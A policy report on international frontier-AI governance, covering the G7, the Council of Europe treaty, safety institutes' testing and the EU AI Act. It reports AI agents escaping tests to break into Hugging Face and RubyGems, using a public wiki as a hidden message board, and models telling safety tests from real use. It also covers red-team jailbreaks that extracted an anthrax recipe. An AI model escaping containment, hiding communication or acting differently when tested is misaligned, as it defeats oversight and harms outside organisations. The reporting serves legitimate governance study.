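The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has no treaty or permanent staff, and its decisions are political promises. But its members are used to coordinating economic policy, and they include the United States, where most frontier developers are based.

The G7's main contribution on advanced AI is the Hiroshima Process, which its leaders began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, two days before the Bletchley Park summit, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. It recommends eleven broad actions, including testing systems for risks before and after release, publishing what they can and cannot do, sharing information about incidents, protecting model weights from theft and helping users recognise AI-generated content. The code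 sets no risk thresholds of the kind that companies later promised in Seoul.

A code like this is hard to monitor if every company describes its compliance in its own way, so the OECD launched a reporting framework in February 2025. Developers answer a common set of questions on how they identify risks, secure their systems, handle incidents and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers. Readers can then compare how two companies say they test for dangerous capabilities without searching through two very different safety frameworks.

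Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had reported when the OECD reviewed the first round in September 2025. Several of the others were smaller companies that do not build frontier models. The OECD does not audit the answers and cannot penalise a company that gives a misleading one or never reports. The framework makes claims easier to compare, but it gives outsiders little help in judging whether those claims are true.

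The G7 updated the framework in May 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, the new version draws on more sources of data and accompanies efforts to spread the OECD's existing system for classifying AI incidents. Shared categories would matter if governments started exchanging incident reports, because otherwise two countries could count the same event differently.

The G7 leaders then met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026, and did not mention the Hiroshima Process in their texts. France had invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce to a working lunch on regulation, networks and infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations. The clearest AI commitments were to protect children, through systems suited to a user's age and coordinated measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. The leaders also discussed supply chains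 and sharing information about incidents. This was a modest return to the subject for a group that had written one of the first codes for advanced AI, especially since new models had found serious flaws in widely used software that spring.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

Among these texts, only the Council of Europe's is a treaty. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe helped negotiate it and can join.

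A country that ratifies the convention must ensure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law throughout their life cycle. It must adopt measures to assess and reduce risks, give people ways to challenge harmful uses, and set up effective oversight. It must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Each country decides how to meet these duties. The convention contains no compute threshold, no list of dangerous capabilities and no special duties for frontier models.

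The convention is looser on companies than on governments. Its duties apply in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For other private activity, a country must "address" the risks, but it can choose whether to apply the convention's duties to companies or take other appropriate measures, and it must declare which. One country could therefore pass a detailed law for developers while another relied mainly on existing laws and guidance, and both could claim to comply.

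Much of the danger from frontier models may arise in areas that the convention exempts. Countries do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test like the one that led to the Hugging Face breach might fall within the convention because it affected outsiders, but a government would have to argue that it does.

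The EU, the United States, Israel and seven members of the Council of Europe, including the United Kingdom, signed the convention on the day it opened for signature. Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. China has not signed. Signing does not oblige a country to carry out the convention's duties. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. A year after it opened for signature, it was still not in force. The Biden administration signed for the United States, where ratification would need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

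Once the Council of Europe's AI convention is in force, its members will report to one another through a regular conference. The convention has no court or inspectors of its own. It would affect frontier developers mainly through national laws, and the EU already has a more detailed law.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

Two days before the Security Council meeting, a group of leaders tried to set a more ambitious agenda. The President of the Republic of Finland published their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which makes three demands:

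1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for evaluators to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and give countries in every region access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene countries when models cross capability thresholds.

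The signatories were leaders or ministers from Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates, along with the president of the European Commission. The press counted 21 or 22 countries rather than 20, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

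The United States and China were absent from the Call. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were absent too. Some of these governments support international action. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global agreement, and seven weeks later France, Japan and the United Kingdom joined the 2026 Paris Declaration, along with five signatories of the Call.

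The Call asks companies to adopt "mandatory" testing, but only a government can make testing mandatory, and no signatory promised to do so at home. The Future of Life Institute went further in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), asking every country to license developers, hold companies and executives liable for serious harm, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. That same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

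### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has proposed its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang suggested it in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies later that year. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the organization, and the city is its tentative headquarters.

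WAICO has moved from a proposal to a founding agreement, but this does not show that the organisation can do anything yet. Chinese officials present it as a way for countries to build their own AI capabilities and narrow the gap with the leaders. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts were sceptical. The experts saw no Western and few African participants, and described WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments. They thought China had so far helped other countries more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

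That discussion took place within days of the signing and mostly reflects the views of Western policy circles, so it may underestimate how attractive the offer is. A government that cannot afford American models, or fears losing access to them, has a practical reason to join. But WAICO's stated purpose is cooperation on development, and nothing announced in July would require a Chinese developer to test a frontier model or report a safety incident.

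The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. It had 24 signatories after a meeting in Washington in June 2026. At that meeting, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement in favour of AI-driven growth. Some of the same experts feared that Pax Silica and WAICO would together split AI governance into two camps.

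### Everyone, or only the countries that matter most?

One argument for universal membership is that most countries depend on AI systems from abroad, and the few governments in whose countries the developers are based may not notice problems elsewhere. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data than in English. For example, it says that safeguards designed for other markets might miss a scam in East Africa that uses local languages and mobile payments.

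Countries without frontier models do not all want the same thing, though. Their governments' emphasis on capacity-building in Geneva suggests that many see safety rules written by rich countries as incomplete, or even as a way to keep the technology from them. Fu Cong appealed to that suspicion when he warned about cliques. Yet Kenya and South Africa signed the Call for Control, which combines safety testing with wider access to expertise, and Liberia's ambassador told the Security Council that hesitation today could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". These governments can seek access and safety together, because a country with its own evaluators is better able to use AI and to refuse a dangerous system.

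A small group of governments with technical staff can agree on a test or an incident form more quickly and easily than all 193 UN members can, particularly if every step requires consensus, as Russia wants. The Panel says that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid changes in AI. Talks among all UN members on detailed safety standards would therefore include many delegations that could not assess the proposals.

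But the argument for a small group depends on having the right members, and the existing ones do not include both the United States and China, which develop almost all frontier models. The G7 includes the United States but not China, WAICO has no Western members, and neither country signed the Call. These groups also exclude most of the world. The United States and China both take part in UN discussions, which is an advantage even when they disagree.

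The UN could supply shared evidence and a place where every country is heard, while smaller groups work out technical standards that others could adopt later. The Center on International Cooperation already sees work at three scales: coalitions of like-minded countries, a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents, and the UN's universal processes. One expert quoted by Tanner and colleagues compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor. But countries would have to agree to follow the UN's lead, and the experts at that meeting expected little of substance from the General Assembly unless the United States and China cooperated on specific issues.

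## How do governments build a shared picture of the risks?

Any agreement on frontier AI depends on its members sharing roughly the same view of the risks, but most governments cannot assess those risks themselves. A few rely on their own AI safety institutes, and an international network tries to make the institutes' tests comparable. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by independent scientists, reviews the published research.

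The United Kingdom founded its institute in November 2023, around the Bletchley Park summit, and now calls it the AI Security Institute.

### How an institute tests a model

An institute can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but it needs that permission to examine a closed model before release. DSIT (2026), the British science ministry, reported in July 2026 that its institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers and had tested more than 30 models.

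The testers then measure what the model can do. In the simplest tests, they give it a long list of questions, and a computer program or another model grades the answers. Tests of hacking ability are closer to real work. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), based on a visit to the institute, describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster.

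A model may score low on a test even though it has the ability being tested, because it refused to answer or misunderstood the task. Testers therefore adjust their prompts and settings to bring out the model's best performance, a process called capability elicitation. A dangerous model looks safe if testers do too little of this, but too much can tune the model to one test and make it look more capable than it is.

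A model may also have a dangerous ability but refuse to use it when asked, so a "red team" attacks its safeguards. The journalists watched four experts ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. When it declined, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. By May 2026 the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested.

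Finally, the testers report their findings to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. They also brief British security agencies, and they keep much of their research private. Canada's institute has argued for being as open as possible about methods while withholding details that would help an attacker, such as test questions about biological weapons. The testers publish selected results, such as the British institute's Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

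Testing clearly changed a product in one 2025 case. The American institute found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with other tricks could take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one working day, and both organisations published accounts that September. Since the fix came before publication, it was the private report that prompted the fix, and publication mainly let others learn from it.

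### London, Washington and Singapore

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the largest and best-funded institutes of its kind in the world. It says its budget is £66 million a year (about $88 million), and it has more than 100 technical staff. Technical staff below the senior leaders earn up to £145,000, and some gave up multimillion-dollar pay at AI companies. The institute has no power to regulate developers or require them to provide a model. It describes its access to their methods as privileged, but its researchers do not learn how the top models are trained.

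The American institute, in the Commerce Department, is much smaller. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, while IFP, a think tank, puts it at $15 million. On these figures, the United Kingdom spends six to nine times as much, although most of the leading developers are American. CAISSI also relies on companies to cooperate voluntarily.

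The centre's leadership has been unstable. The government hired and fired a director within days in April 2026, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent agency has been filling in. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money.

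The centre has also become less open. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked the White House about reports that the centre had been ordered to stop publishing its test results, and by November the Associated Press was reporting that it had stopped. NIST, the centre's parent agency, lists at least one exception, an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026. If the centre publishes findings on Chinese models but withholds those on American ones, other governments will get a lopsided picture of the risks.

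Singapore's institute is a research body at Nanyang Technological University. It is part of a centre that the government set up in 2022 with S$50 million for work on digital trust in general, which is hard to compare with the annual British and American budgets. The institute cannot compel companies to cooperate either. It has concentrated on testing methods, especially for different languages and complete applications built on a model. Researchers can do much of this work with open-weight models, so the institute depends less on the voluntary cooperation of American developers.

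### What happened when access stopped

In September 2026 the British institute learned that its access to new models was fragile. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the British testers until American agencies had examined them, according to a *Politico* report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A senior US official described the request as standing policy and explained: "they're American companies".

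The administration soon reversed its decision. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported on 12 October that developers could again give the institute early access to their models. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count 17 days of interruption. They conclude that the institute can no longer take early access for granted, and that only legislation could give it a right to see models. They would like it to do more work that does not depend on such access, such as research on verification.

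Open-weight models are the easiest to test because nobody can withhold them once they are released, but by then a warning comes too late to keep them from the public. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the hacking abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A government that learns of a new hacking ability from a closed model may therefore have only a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar abilities.

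### The international network

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, following up on a statement of intent from the Seoul summit. The network's *Mission Statement* (2024) lists them as Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India have since formed similar institutes but are not members.

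After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the United Kingdom as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name may also have made it easier for the Trump administration, which had already removed "safety" from its own institute's name, to stay in the network.

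The network now works mostly on methods. It published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and presented its first guide for evaluators at a meeting in Seoul that July. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names tests of AI agents as a priority for future guides. Some members also cooperate in pairs. For example, the British and Australian governments agreed in May 2026 to work together on AI security.

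*Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, explains how to choose a test, run it and check the grading. It covers only automated tests, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attacks on safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of how a model tends to behave. It also leaves out "human uplift" studies, which measure whether people do better at a task with a model than without it. The network's members have so far agreed on the easier part of the problem, since the omitted tests bear most directly on loss of control and on help for would-be makers of biological weapons.

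### Why the same test gives different results

The network has run joint exercises to find out whether institutes can get comparable results. In the first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean testers examined Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its use of several languages and its tendency to invent facts when answering from a given document. They found that even minor differences in method could affect the results.

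Two testers can give the same model different scores on the same questions. Suppose a model can correctly answer 70 of 100 questions but refuses to answer 20 of those 70. A tester who counts each refusal as a failure gives it 50%. A tester who rewords the prompts until the model stops refusing gives it 70%. Under the guide, evaluators should therefore use the same grading criteria for every model, but they may vary the prompts when they want to measure the most a model can do.

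The next exercise compared models' answers across languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The United States is not among the participants listed. The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to get around safeguards. Another AI model and human reviewers assessed the answers.

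The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated grader's reliability varied too, so if a model appears less safe in Telugu, the cause may be the model or the grader. A literal translation can also turn a realistic request into one that no local speaker would make. The participants recommended adapting prompts to local culture and giving human reviewers clearer instructions.

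A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the United Kingdom led the work on cyberattacks. The participants were mainly looking for problems in their testing methods, so the results are weak evidence of which agents are safest.

An evaluator's budget also affects its results. In July 2026 the British institute warned that cheap tests can understate how well a model can hack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). Agents often do better when testers pay for more computation and let them keep trying, so a poorer institute could honestly report that a model is fairly safe while a richer one finds it dangerous. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to begin with light tests and to decide beforehand which results would change a decision.

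### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley Park commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. For the second edition, published on 3 February 2026, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and they had full discretion over the content, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments can therefore comment but cannot veto findings they dislike. Like the UN's scientific panel, the experts make no policy recommendations.

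The *International AI Safety Report 2026* examines what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how well people can manage them. It found rapid progress, especially in mathematics, programming and autonomous work, and concluded that safeguards were not keeping up. A commentary with the same title (Fattahi, 2026) highlights the findings that 23% of the best-performing biological AI tools had potential for misuse and that an AI agent had reached the top 5% in a cybersecurity competition.

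Some models can tell a safety test from ordinary use, which is the most troubling conclusion for the institutes and one the UN panel later echoed. The experts also say the risks remain hard to manage because new abilities are difficult to predict, researchers do not understand well how models work, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold information, according to the summary in heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

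A review of published research always lags behind the technology. Two months after this edition appeared, Anthropic announced Mythos, which made the passages on cybersecurity look dated. The British institute published its own findings on Mythos six days after the announcement. Governments need quick tests of individual models as well as the report's review of the whole field.

### Does shared evidence lead to shared rules?

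The network's work may help legislators, who can only require a good evaluation if experts broadly agree on what one is. In the EU, though, the rule came first. The EU's Code of Practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guide, published a year later, cites that requirement. The 2026 Paris Declaration also relies on the network. Its signatories hope the network will make methods and results "more comparable and accessible to countries across different regions", according to the version published by the Government of the Netherlands.

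The two governments with the best access to models provide little support for the claim. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested more than 30 models, yet it wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Its American counterpart's official duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The two institutes can fully agree on a model's capabilities while their governments disagree on how to respond.

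Mythos probably came closest to changing American policy. By late May 2026 the Trump administration was considering rules similar to Britain's for vetting models. The British findings may have contributed, but Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos from the public could have had the same effect. The administration settled on a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

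Evidence also cannot settle how much risk a country should accept in return for economic growth or a lead over its rivals. Ministers in Seoul hoped to agree on common thresholds but never did. The network's guide explicitly excludes the interpretation of results, so two governments could therefore make opposite decisions about a release based on the same score.

A government may have no legal power to act on a bad test result, even if it wants to. The British MP Anneliese Dodds complained in Parliament that the institute's testing before release had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualised images. Such images are not among the institute's main concerns, and it has no power to block a model. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Dodds pointed out that even Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, now wanted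 mandatory vetting before release.

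## What does the EU AI Act require of frontier developers?

The EU's AI Act mostly regulates AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers the general-purpose models that many of these products run on. The chapter's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of older models have until 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

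### Two tiers of duties

The lower tier covers all general-purpose models. The developer, which the Act calls a "provider", must keep technical documentation up to date and give the companies that build on its model the information they need. It must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

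Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. Their developers must:

- evaluate the model, including by attacking its safeguards;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks it creates;
- track serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

### Which models are in each tier?

The European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to its *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. This threshold is only indicative. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, however much computation went into it.

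The threshold for systemic risk is a hundred times higher and has more legal weight. Under *Article 51* of the Act, as published by the European Commission, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it does once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The aim was to capture the most advanced models. Only a handful of companies were developing such models when the Commission explained the threshold in *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024).

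A developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after it meets the threshold or learns that it will, and it usually learns early. A company that spread a training run of 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP evenly over 90 days would pass the 10^25 threshold on day 20. But it would have reserved the chips months before, so it would have known before training began that it would pass the threshold. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the same argument appears in the Act's recitals (its explanatory preamble).

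The developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It has to base its argument on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). If the Commission rejects the argument, the upper-tier duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the model's size, training data, capabilities and reach, including whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU use it. This partly answers the objection that small models can be dangerous. The Commission must adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect better algorithms or hardware. The version of the Act in force since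 late July 2026 still has the original figure.

### Following the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act sets out the duties of developers of models with systemic risk in a few lines. The details are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains ten commitments for these developers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects these companies to test and secure their models.

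A company that follows the Code first writes a safety framework that describes its risk thresholds, the safeguards it will need at each one, who is responsible, and when it will run quick tests during training. The framework must also estimate when the company will build a model that passes the highest threshold any of its models has reached. The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

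Next, the company identifies the systemic risks. It must consider four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It also has to look for others, using information about similar models and past incidents, and write scenarios of how each could lead to harm.

The company then decides how much risk it will accept. For each compulsory risk, it defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. One tier for biological weapons might be helping an expert save time, and the next might be guiding a novice through the whole process. The company must leave a safety margin, because its testers may have missed an ability, the model may improve after the tests, and users may get around the safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not go ahead with development, release or use until it has reduced the risk. The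 companies promised something similar in Seoul, and they still choose the tiers themselves, but they now have to justify their decisions to a regulator.

The company must do the full evaluation before release, using methods that are at least state of the art, including open-ended testing for unexpected abilities. It then estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can use numbers or just a label such as "moderate", so two companies' estimates may be impossible to compare.

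Independent outside evaluators must also assess the model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions: the company has already shown the model to be about as safe as a comparable one, or it cannot find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. A company that uses an exception must justify it to the AI Office. The evaluators need adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations, its written reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards.

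After release, the company must give some outside evaluators free access to continue testing. It may not retaliate against those who follow its rules, and it normally cannot delay their publications by more than 30 business days. Without these protections, researchers would depend on the company's goodwill.

The company puts its results and reasons in a Model Report, which the AI Office should have by the time of release. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can check whether the company's interpretation of the results is plausible. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends a shorter one with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office does not have to approve the report before release. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary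 to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Companies must update the report when its safety case weakens, and generally every six months for their most capable models. They must also protect model weights from theft, unless a more capable model is already available for anyone to download.

Finally, the Code turns the Act's "without undue delay" into deadlines for a first incident report:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline after the company learns of its model's role |
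|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A company must report an incident if it reasonably suspects that its model was involved. It then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. US state laws use different deadlines and definitions.

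### Who signed, and what does signing change?

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The April version of the list had 28 names, but none of the eight no longer listed was a major frontier developer. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

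Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. The list of signatories also includes no Chinese developers, although Chinese companies make some of the most capable open-weight models.

A company that refuses to sign the Code of Practice must still comply with the Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the Code is one way to comply and that companies are free to use others. A signatory that follows the Code can expect less paperwork and more legal certainty, while a company outside it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, and signing it without following it does not demonstrate compliance at all.

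### Who enforces the rules, and against whom?

An American or Chinese developer that offers its models in the EU has the same duties under the Act as a French one. Developers outside the EU generally must also appoint a representative inside it. The EU can regulate these developers because it controls access to its market, so the Act largely does not apply to a company that never offers its model there.

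The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models, through the AI Office. Member countries supervise most of the AI systems built on them, and many were slow to prepare. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 had notified the Commission of their main contact point, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. This delay matters much less for frontier models, because national authorities don't supervise them. Member countries can still advise the Commission through the AI Board.

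The AI Office's main problem is that it has too few staff. Its model evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Britain's AI Security Institute has far more technical staff, although it has no enforcement role.

The Commission can request documents, test a model itself or through hired experts, and demand the access needed for testing. It can order a developer to meet its duties or reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that such an order normally follows a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

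The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading answers, even if the model turns out to be safe.

### What has the Commission done since August 2026?

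The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 developers on 24 August 2026, according to the lawyer Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers with systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about Article 55. The Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission was using its new powers for the first time.

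The Commission's tone sharpened in September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and Anthropic had disclosed that a model it was testing had gained access to three outside organisations. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned a possible recall. The EU's cybersecurity agency was already testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

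The incidents also exposed a weakness in the reporting rules. A regulator that depends on companies to report their own failures may not notice a missing report until someone else finds the incident. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), OpenAI did not report an escape in May 2026 in which its models reached RubyGems, a service where programmers share code. The duty to report already applied then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone. OpenAI did report a later case, in which its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, but Regnier would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported the case without undue delay.

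In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about the summer's breaches, after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By late November, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it had gone on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

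Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. The Commission would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its powers, it had asked many questions but had opened no formal case against either.

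### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Any case over the summer's incidents would probably depend on whether this exemption covers them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified this as the main question in the inquiry.

The Commission holds that a developer must manage systemic risk from the start of a model's main training run until the model is retired. This is a sensible reading of the safety duties, because a duty that began only at release could hardly require a company to assess a model beforehand. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

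Some lawyers disagree. Gianmarco Gori of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a model goes on the market, and that its application to unreleased models is unclear. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of an AI system, and an accidental escape is not a planned trial.

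OpenAI and Anthropic have a harder time making this argument because both signed the Code, which explicitly covers development before release. But signing the Code does not extend the law. If they broke a promise that goes further than the Act, the Commission could stop accepting the Code as proof that they comply, but it could fine them only for breaching the Act itself. Until a court rules, the Commission has a stronger legal basis for investigating how a company manages the risks of models that it already sells in the EU.

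Even a ban might achieve little after an escape. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators consider preventive measures, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem.

### What did the Digital Omnibus change?

The Digital Omnibus is a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026 to simplify its digital rules. Its main effect on the AI Act was to delay the rules on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as machinery. The Omnibus also banned, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without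 their consent.

The Omnibus gave ordinary businesses more time to comply, but it did not delay frontier developers' duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's powers to enforce them.

### Cost, vagueness and late releases

Critics say the rules cost too much, are too vague, and lead companies to release models late in Europe or not at all.

To follow the Code, a developer needs reports, outside evaluators, and risk oversight staff who do not also run research or products. But many of the Code's measures have precedents in the industry. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared a late draft of the safety measures with what leading companies had already promised or were doing. The Code adds the most work for companies that had done little before. For instance, it expects some form of internal audit, which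 most of the companies that SaferAI assessed did not have in their frameworks. Smaller companies can use simpler procedures, and a developer can reuse earlier assessments that are still valid.

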